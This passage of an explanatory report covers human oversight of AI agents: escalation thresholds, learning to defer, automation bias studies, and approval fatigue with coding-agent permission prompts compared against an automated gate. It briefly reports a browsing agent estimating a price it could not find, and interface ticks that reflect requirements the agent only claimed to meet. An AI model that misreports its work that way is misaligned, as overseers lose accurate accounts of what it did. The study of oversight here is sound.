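DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive nearly the same rule from the agent's side. Assuming the person is always right, they prove that costs are lowest if the agent escalates whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *r*/*L*. For the order with €500 at stake, the threshold is 96%. If the officer catches only half of the errors, it falls to 1 − *r*/(*c* × *L*), or 92%, because her review is worth less. An agent that is right 98% of the time should go ahead in both cases. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to content moderation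 and calculates the cost of a review from the moderators' time and hourly pay.

The officer may not have time for all the orders the rule selects. If it selects 200 a day and she can review only 80, the hospital should rank them by *p* × *c* × *L* and send her the top 80. If reviewing the last of those saves €60 on average, then reviewing any other order in its place effectively costs €60 in lost savings, so the true cost of a review is higher when she is busy.

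*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models escalation when cases wait in a queue. The drawbacks of escalating a case include the extra waiting it causes for later cases. The threshold for escalation therefore changes with the backlog, and when the queue is full, no more cases can go to a person. An order that would have reached the officer at nine in the morning may go straight to the supplier at four in the afternoon. That makes sense as a way to use her time, but it would be hard to explain to a patient harmed by the afternoon order.

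The catch rate may also fall as the officer gets more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each escalation uses up. He simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software, and chose mostly hard cases. A language model scored the risk of each action, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer who was perfect for a set number of reviews and then became less reliable. When the reviewer stayed perfect for 50 reviews, the best policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated. When reliability fell after 10 or 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions.

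The simulation involved no people, and Turan acknowledges that its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the percentages are weak evidence about real reviewers. But the simulation does show a flaw in treating *c* as a constant. A hospital that lowers its threshold to be safe may get a lower catch rate on the orders that matter most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that spreading a fixed amount of attention over every case leaves less for each one. It adds that a risk score alone doesn't help a reviewer much, because the reviewer must either search for the problem again or trust the score.

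### Using the machine's confidence

The rule needs a value of *p* for each order, but an average of 2% hides the differences between orders. In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to someone else. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) traces the idea to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, and researchers now apply it to language models. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers, sets its confidence thresholds to meet a target error rate. It has a fast model, then a slower one, and a person as the final stage.

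The model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) answered 1,218 test questions and got 89 wrong (7.3%). Only 25 of those errors were among the 975 answers it was most confident about (2.6%), so the other 243 answers contained 64. Someone who checked only those 243 would find that about one in four was wrong, which is a much better use of attention than checking at random. But even a perfect reviewer would have left the 25 confident errors in place, and one who caught half of the errors she saw would have left 57 in total.

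*HARISSA* (2026) reports a similar gain on medical questions. Passing 8.7% of them to a person removed 32% of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times as many as passing on the same share at random. The choice of confidence measure also matters. When 10% of a set of reasoning questions were held back, the best measure left wrong answers on 4.9% of all questions, and the worst reported measure left them on 7.9%.

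To help a person choose which outputs to check, a confidence score must be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence. Suppose the purchasing agent gives 98% to every order and is right 98% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the officer decide which orders to open. Another agent might give 60% to every good order and 50% to every bad one. It is badly calibrated, but she could find every bad order by opening those with the lowest scores first. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. For the hospital, though, ranking is enough only if every order has the same amount at stake. To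 weigh a doubtful €500 order against a fairly safe €50,000 one, it needs realistic probabilities.

Agents with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and decides, for instance, whether a scan was followed by kidney injury. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In 1,000 audits, that would be 96 more files for clinicians to read. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation services, and they tested only one kind of work. Still, a buyer who compares agents only by accuracy could easily pick the one that needs more supervision.

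Withholding doubtful answers also affects the people who receive those cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI system that could hide its unreliable predictions. Hiding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had (false negatives). A hospital that sends its officer the hardest orders without a recommendation should expect some new mistakes, even though it prevents some of the old ones.

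### Training a model to know its reviewer

Selective prediction considers only whether the machine is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer, a method for training a model to pass cases to people, also considers whether the person would do better. (The name uses "defer" for what is here called escalation.) Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. It trains two things together: a model that gives answers, and a rule *d* that is 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. The aim is to minimise the average of

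(1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × *H*,

where *M* is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *H* is the same for the human's answer. Only the answer that the system uses counts towards the total. The best possible rule sends a case to the person when her chance of being right on it is at least as high as the model's.

Low confidence alone therefore isn't a reason to escalate. If the agent has a 90% chance of being right about an order of gloves and the officer has 95%, she should get it. If the agent has only a 60% chance of choosing the right laboratory software and she has 50%, sending her the choice would make an error more likely, and it should probably go to the laboratory instead. The test of 1,218 questions shows the same effect with a second model as the reviewer. The first model was right 92.7% of the time and the second 87.5%. Passing the least confident 10% of answers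 to the second model raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but passing on half of all answers lowered it to 87.7%.

To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. The hospital may not have them. If the officer saw the agent's recommendation before she approved an order, the log doesn't show what she would have decided alone. The standard objective also counts every mistake equally and ignores the time she spends on review, so the hospital would have to account for how serious each mistake is and how long review takes.

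The method fails when the model is wrong with high confidence. If the agent wrongly reads "800" as cartons with 99% confidence, the rule lets it handle the order without a person seeing it. A different trigger, such as a quantity ten times last month's, would stop the order regardless of the agent's confidence.

A rule for choosing which outputs a person must see also fails when the reviewer's performance changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A rule trained on their average performance would overestimate how well they perform in the late morning. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that workload also affects whether experts are available.

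Mou and colleagues give the system a running record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, so it sends her fewer cases when she is doing badly. This beat the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although all the reviewers were simulated. In practice, the system learns about her only from cases it sent her that someone later verified, and verifying a hospital order could take weeks. Even with better data, the system could rate the officer as tired and stop sending her orders without her knowing, which would leave her no chance to refuse them even though she still had the authority.

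### Who sets the threshold

A finance director might set the officer's threshold, or she might inherit a default from the company that sold the agent. If nobody sets one, the model's behaviour determines it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and worked out the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. A supplier that swapped one for the other could therefore change how many orders reach the officer, even if nobody changed a setting.

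Instructions help somewhat. Telling a small Qwen model that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of right choices from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it also reason at length raised this to 78.8%. Training it to calculate step by step which option was better raised it to 100%, even on a kind of decision it hadn't trained on. But the score fell to about 84% when the researchers stopped supplying the model's likely accuracy, *p*, because the model made up a figure. It had learned to apply the rule but still needed to be given *p*. Without such a figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations tested. None of the eight is among today's leading models, so the exact numbers matter less than how widely they vary.

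People may not agree on a threshold either. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions while playing three reviewer roles. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but some of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which better measurement can't settle. In a hospital, an accountant may count only the price of wasted gloves in the loss *L*, while a ward nurse also counts the infections, so whoever sets *L* has already made part of the officer's decision.

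A small change to a threshold can take many decisions away from a person. Suppose someone lowers *p* in the software from 2% to 0.2% after a good month of results. The break-even loss rises from €2,000 to €20,000, and the officer no longer sees orders with losses between those amounts, although her job description still says that she approves risky orders. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be overloaded long before a failure gets through, without anyone noticing. An officer with too few cases has even less reason to complain than one with too many.

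The system may not correct itself either. Saketos and colleagues point out that when a system accepts an answer without review, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. Suppose that 10% of the orders from a new supplier are wrong, but the first five that the officer checks are fine, which would happen 59% of the time. A system that relies on this record alone would classify the orders as safe, stop escalating them, and get no more evidence. The researchers' algorithm instead uses a deliberately low accuracy figure until it has enough reviews. By their formula, in a planned run of 1,000 orders, five correct out of five counts as an accuracy of only 17%, and a hundred out of a hundred counts as 92%.

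This also matters for the Singapore principle, which lets an organisation relax approval as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable if the organisation keeps collecting evidence of reliability after the approvals stop. *When Not to Automate* (2026) argues that an institution must own and document its thresholds, and favours cautious ones because an organisation can automate a human role later but may not be able to undo the damage from automating too early. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes fixing thresholds in advance and requiring a written reason for any later change. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), supervisors monitor the number of alerts and the share of cases the system escalates, and adjust the thresholds when these drift.

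From those figures, the hospital could tell that its officer now gets 20 orders a day instead of 80, but not whether the agent had improved or had just become more confident. To find out, she has to check some of the orders she isn't sent. Checking ten a day would take an hour and cover 400 orders in forty working days. If she recognised every mistake, she would expect to find about 8 wrong orders at an error rate of 2%, and about 16 if the rate had doubled.

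## How well people judge when to rely on an output

When an order reaches the purchasing officer in time, she still has to judge it. She can accept it, by acting on it or by deferring to the agent, or reject it. The order may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | She accepts the order | She rejects the order |
|---|---|---|
| The order is right | Appropriate reliance: the gloves arrive | Under-reliance: the wards wait for gloves they need |
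| The order is wrong | Over-reliance: 800 cartons arrive | Appropriate reliance: she stops the cartons |

People over-rely on outputs when they accept wrong ones and under-rely when they reject right ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong, leads to over-reliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine does better, leads to under-reliance. A single mistake doesn't prove that a person has either tendency. If 99 in 100 routine orders are right and the wrong one looks just like the others, a person who accepts it hasn't ignored any warning sign.

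An officer can avoid over-reliance completely by rejecting every order, or under-reliance by accepting every order. The hospital therefore has to count both mistakes to know whether her review helps.

### When a review adds errors

Suppose the agent gets a share *e* of its orders wrong and the officer reviews all of them. She replaces a share *c* of the wrong orders with right ones, which is her catch rate. She also replaces a share *w* of the right orders with wrong ones, which is her wrongful override rate. Without her, the error rate is *e*. With her, it is

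*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*,

where the first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Her review reduces errors only if this total is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If an agent gets 5% of orders wrong, and an officer catches 40% of the wrong orders but wrongly overrides 3% of the right ones, she corrects 2.0% of all orders and spoils 2.85%. Out of 1,000 orders, the agent alone would get 50 wrong, while the agent and officer together would get 58 or 59 wrong. To break even, she would have to catch 57% of the wrong orders or spoil no more than about 2.1% of the right ones. At her current rates, she would break even if the agent were wrong 7% of the time.

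Her 3% rate of wrongful overrides applies to 950 orders, while her 40% catch rate applies to only 50, so she has to be selective. Suppose she replaces the agent's answers with her own on randomly chosen orders, and her answers are right a share *a* of the time. Then *c* is proportional to *a* and *w* to 1 − *a*, and the condition becomes *a* > 1 − *e*, which means that overriding at random helps only if she is more accurate than the agent. If she is less accurate, she can improve the results only by choosing well which orders to override.

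The calculation assumes that each order has one right version, that every order gets a review, and that *c* and *w* stay the same whichever agent she reviews. The last assumption is the most doubtful. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such teams that includes the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's. When the correlation is high, both make mistakes on the same items. An officer who also thinks in cartons won't catch "gloves: 800" however carefully she reads it. The two rates also tend to change together, since a warning to be more suspicious would probably make her reject more orders, both good and bad.

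The condition also treats both mistakes as equally bad, whereas the earlier veto formula weighted each by its cost. With the figures above, her review saves money if a wrong order that goes through costs more than 1.425 times as much as a good one she spoils. Suppose a wrong order costs €1,000 to put right and a spoiled one costs €100 in delay. Over 1,000 orders, her review prevents €20,000 of losses and causes €2,850, so the hospital should keep it even though it increases the number of mistakes.

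Her review can also do more harm than good when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, she corrects 4.0% of orders and wrongly holds up 2.7%, so there are fewer mistakes. But if the orders are for an urgent drug, and holding up a good order does twice as much harm as letting a bad one through, her review causes more harm than it prevents.

Studies rarely report *c* and *w* directly, but their counts sometimes allow a rough estimate. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors who looked for signs of disease in the gullet, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and ended with a wrong diagnosis. In about 5%, they reached or kept the right diagnosis even though the AI was wrong. The counts imply that the AI was right in roughly 85% of cases and the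 doctors, after seeing its suggestions, in roughly 74%. Their catch rate was therefore around 36% and their wrongful override rate around 19%.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers broader evidence than a single endoscopy study. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the officer does.

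Hedges' *g* measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was a little larger in tasks where people chose among set options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a small gain that could have been due to chance.

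The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people did different tasks using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to defer to it every time. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have given an accuracy between 73% and 81%, so they must have been good at telling which answers to trust. The researchers suspect that people who know a task better are also better at judging when to trust themselves on it.

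These experiments mostly used AI from before the spread of chatbots, but the loss also appears in newer research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20. These results don't support the hope that the loss was disappearing, which had been reasonable given that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023 alone (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

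AI agents searched for the papers used in *AutoAnalysis*, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI from another company found no wrong figures in 30 more, but it could miss the same errors as the first AI. The results also vary greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

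The negative average compares the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and the researchers learned which that was only after the experiment. A hospital has to choose between its officer and its agent beforehand, which is another reason not to read the average as a case for removing the person. Still, if AI systems go on improving faster than the people who review them, more tasks will move into the group where a person's involvement made the results worse.

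A hospital could also divide the work instead of having the officer check all of it. For the gloves, the agent might work out quantities and compare prices, while the officer decides which brands the surgeons can use. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, but the researchers can't tell whether it caused them.

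### Accepting wrong advice

Most advice in such experiments is good, so average results can hide how people respond to bad advice, and some researchers therefore plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

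Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed set had errors in only half of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by an average of about 28 points. Looking at the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group did.

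Doctors also make mistakes unaided, and the trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can badly mislead even experts if they have reason to trust it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced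 readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictitious and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. The experiment still resembles the officer's case, because her agent also earned her trust through a run of good orders.

However, people do recognize some incorrect advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that separated the effects of correct and incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but people agreed with it less often than with correct advice in the studies that measured agreement. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

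### Rejecting good advice

People who trust their own judgment over a model's do worse when the model is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 doctors a language model in addition to their usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, which is no real difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have gained so little from the model because they rejected its good suggestions, and others because they asked it poor questions.

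*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted its recommendation, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's recommendation more often than trainees did, but were right in only 11 of 26 such cases. Seeing the AI's output still improved diagnosis overall, since clinicians corrected 384 mistakes afterward and abandoned only 46 correct diagnoses.

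*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, which took place outside medicine. The study, done for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve simulated hiring or lending decisions, choosing between two candidates each time. The candidates were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and played a lending game. The professionals earned more if the candidates they chose had done well.

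Gaudeul and colleagues had three groups of participants choose between candidates. One group had no AI, another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. Even when the AI graded one candidate two points above the other, participants chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

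Yet the same professionals also relied too much on the AI in one respect, following the discriminatory recommendations as often as the fair ones. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The advice had this effect even though it did not make them much better at picking good candidates.

The experiment also shows that an output can be right by one standard and wrong by another. The generic AI predicted performance somewhat more accurately than the fair one because it used gender and nationality. A banker who rejected its advice on principle would have lost money and, by that measure, relied on it too little. Few participants seem to have rejected it systematically, or they would have followed the fair AI more often. In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness,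 and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving them that guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Fluent wording and explanations

The officer can rarely redo the agent's work, so she judges an order partly by how it looks. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Software developers similarly treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Fluent wording plausibly makes people accept more wrong answers, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no clinical studies that had tested this directly.

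Explanations give people something to check, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that gave them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic, including gender, had affected a candidate's grade, and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Explanations may therefore help most when they make an output quicker to check, and do harm when they only give the impression that someone has already checked it.

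Agents make this harder because they have many steps to explain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent as it used a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants could watch the agent work, read its steps, look at screenshots and take over. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's own website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

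The second study compared different summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect easier questions. Participants who approved a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. It did look reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

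For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with this interface and 72.9% with the original, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. They found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

The new interface also seems to have removed a useful warning, the doubt participants felt when they wrongly approved an answer. With the original interface, they rated their confidence at 5.05 out of 7 when they rightly approved an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly approved one. With the new one, the ratings were 4.71 and 4.82. The researchers suspect that the cause was the green ticks beside requirements marked as complete. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so they also appeared beside requirements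 the agent had only claimed to meet.

Sometimes participants couldn't have placed an answer in the reliance table. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who noticed disagreed about which price to use. One participant asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that one of the six was missing, and decided that five was good enough. The officer can't find out from a system whether an order is right if she is still working out what she wants.

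### Stated confidence and answering first

One remedy is to tell people how likely the machine is to be wrong, most simply through a general warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such a warning made students less likely to adopt an AI's bias in an invented diagnostic task. But a general warning doesn't help the officer choose between two orders, because she needs a signal that differs between them.

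*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

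This is encouraging, but the planted errors may have made the traffic light look more effective than it is. A researcher had inserted them into ChatGPT's answers, so there was no particular reason to expect the same errors from the other models. Different models often make the same errors without any being planted, and a wrong recommendation could then get a green light. The trial also can't show whether the warning or the traffic light was responsible for the result. In the 2024 meta-analysis, stating the machine's confidence made no significant difference overall.

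Another remedy is to change when people see the output. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Designers can prevent this by making people answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs with about 200 people who had to replace ingredients in meals. One of the other designs made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and the other showed it only on request. The designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

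Answering before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee good judgement afterwards. The doctors in the endoscopy study and the clinicians who looked at ears all made their own diagnosis first, and many then stuck with a wrong one. In the endoscopy study, experts were also more likely than others to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show whether the order made this worse. But someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up, so a hospital that has clinicians answer first should watch for under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

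Answering first also takes more work when the output took forty steps to produce. The officer can't negotiate with five suppliers herself each time to form an independent view. She could instead write down a rough expectation before she opens the order, such as "about 800 boxes, from one of our usual suppliers". That takes a few seconds and would help her notice the cartons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing cognitive forcing with agents but haven't done so. All of these experiments were also short, and people may judge differently after hours of approving outputs.

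### When deferring is justified

If reviews can add errors, the officer is sometimes right to let the agent's judgement stand. She has good grounds to defer when the agent has a measured record on similar cases, she knows how it tends to fail, and she has no relevant information that it lacks.

The record has to be a count of outcomes, because impressions are unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that even doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The count also has to be large enough. Suppose the officer checks 300 routine glove orders and finds no mistakes. An agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right, so this agent's error rate is probably below 1%. After 30 orders without a mistake, she could only say that the rate is probably below about 10%.

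A low error rate isn't enough reason to defer to the agent, because she might make even fewer errors. The hospital can compare them by having her decide a sample of orders before she sees the agent's recommendations, and later checking both against what the wards needed. If she is wrong on 4% of routine orders and the agent on 1%, she should defer to it on those orders unless she can pick out its mistakes.

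She also needs to know which kinds of orders the agent gets wrong, because an average error rate doesn't show this. An agent that is wrong on 1% of orders might be wrong on nearly every order whose quantity lacks a unit. An officer who knows this can check those orders herself and defer to the agent on the rest. If nobody knows why the agent fails, its next mistake could just as easily be in the most expensive order of the year.

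The best reason not to defer to an agent is having information it lacks. Surgeons' complaints about the fit of a brand, or a recall notice the agent can't read, would justify overriding even an agent with an excellent record. But people overestimate what they know. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment believed they could judge a candidate's particular situation and softer qualities better than an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found that these professionals also favoured candidates like themselves.

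The hospital can test such beliefs by recording why the officer overrode each order and whether she was right. If most of the overrides she bases on surgeons' complaints prove correct, she does have information the agent lacks. If the overrides she bases on a bad feeling about a supplier are right only a third of the time, as the clinicians' rejections were, she should defer more often in such cases. The hospital may still want her to decide some of these cases herself, for legitimacy or accountability or to keep up the skill she needs to disagree, but it should then accept some loss of accuracy.

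Her reasons for deferring can also stop applying without any change on her screen. A new supplier's orders may differ from those in the record. And if the vendor replaces the model inside the agent, the 300 clean orders will have come from a model the hospital no longer uses.

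## What happens when people must approve again and again

Most experiments on reliance ask people to judge a few cases, but a purchasing officer may approve orders all day for months. The best evidence on the effects of repeated approval comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. These agents often request permission, and the companies that make them can count the responses. The counts suggest that approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, is common. Anthropic now cites it as a reason to use an automated gate, a program or model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver.

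### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The model chooses a command to run on her computer, and the software around the model checks the command against her settings before it can run. The software blocks the command if a rule forbids it. If no rule covers it, she sees the command and must approve or reject it. The model then receives the outcome and chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls this Manual mode. The agent can read files freely but must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

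This developer is a human in the loop, but she may not know enough to answer well. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in setup.py. The prompt looks the same whether that code installs a library or deletes her work. Of the 290 user reports examined in that paper, 105 involved a problem with user review. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with a few reports having both problems.

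Agents also take many actions for each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each user message led to around ten agent actions on average. A typical session had about four exchanges, or roughly forty actions, although actions that only read files need no approval.

### How approving becomes a habit

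A new user may read every command before approving it. Nearly all of them are harmless, so reading brings her no visible benefit, and each prompt interrupts her work. If one command in 200 is dangerous, she has a 61% chance of seeing none in her first hundred. She could approve all hundred unread and conclude from experience that this is safe.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compares repeated approval to answering alarms in an emergency room. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he describes a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms, she becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. He calls this "normalization of deviance", in which shortcuts that cause no disaster become the normal way of working. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study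 of software practitioners, identifies pressure to deliver as another cause. It concludes that developers may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a company shouldn't take a long run of approvals as proof that they trust the agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to say no. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

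Many users have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them, and 62% of users have at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer carries out directly. Some have a good reason, since Anthropic recommends the mode for isolated environments where an agent can do little damage. The others may have barely used the check they gave up, but they can no longer approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it.

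### Human testers and an automated gate

Anthropic compared people with its own automated gate, auto mode, in a study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the research company that ran the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

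Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too, so a tired person adds little as a second check.

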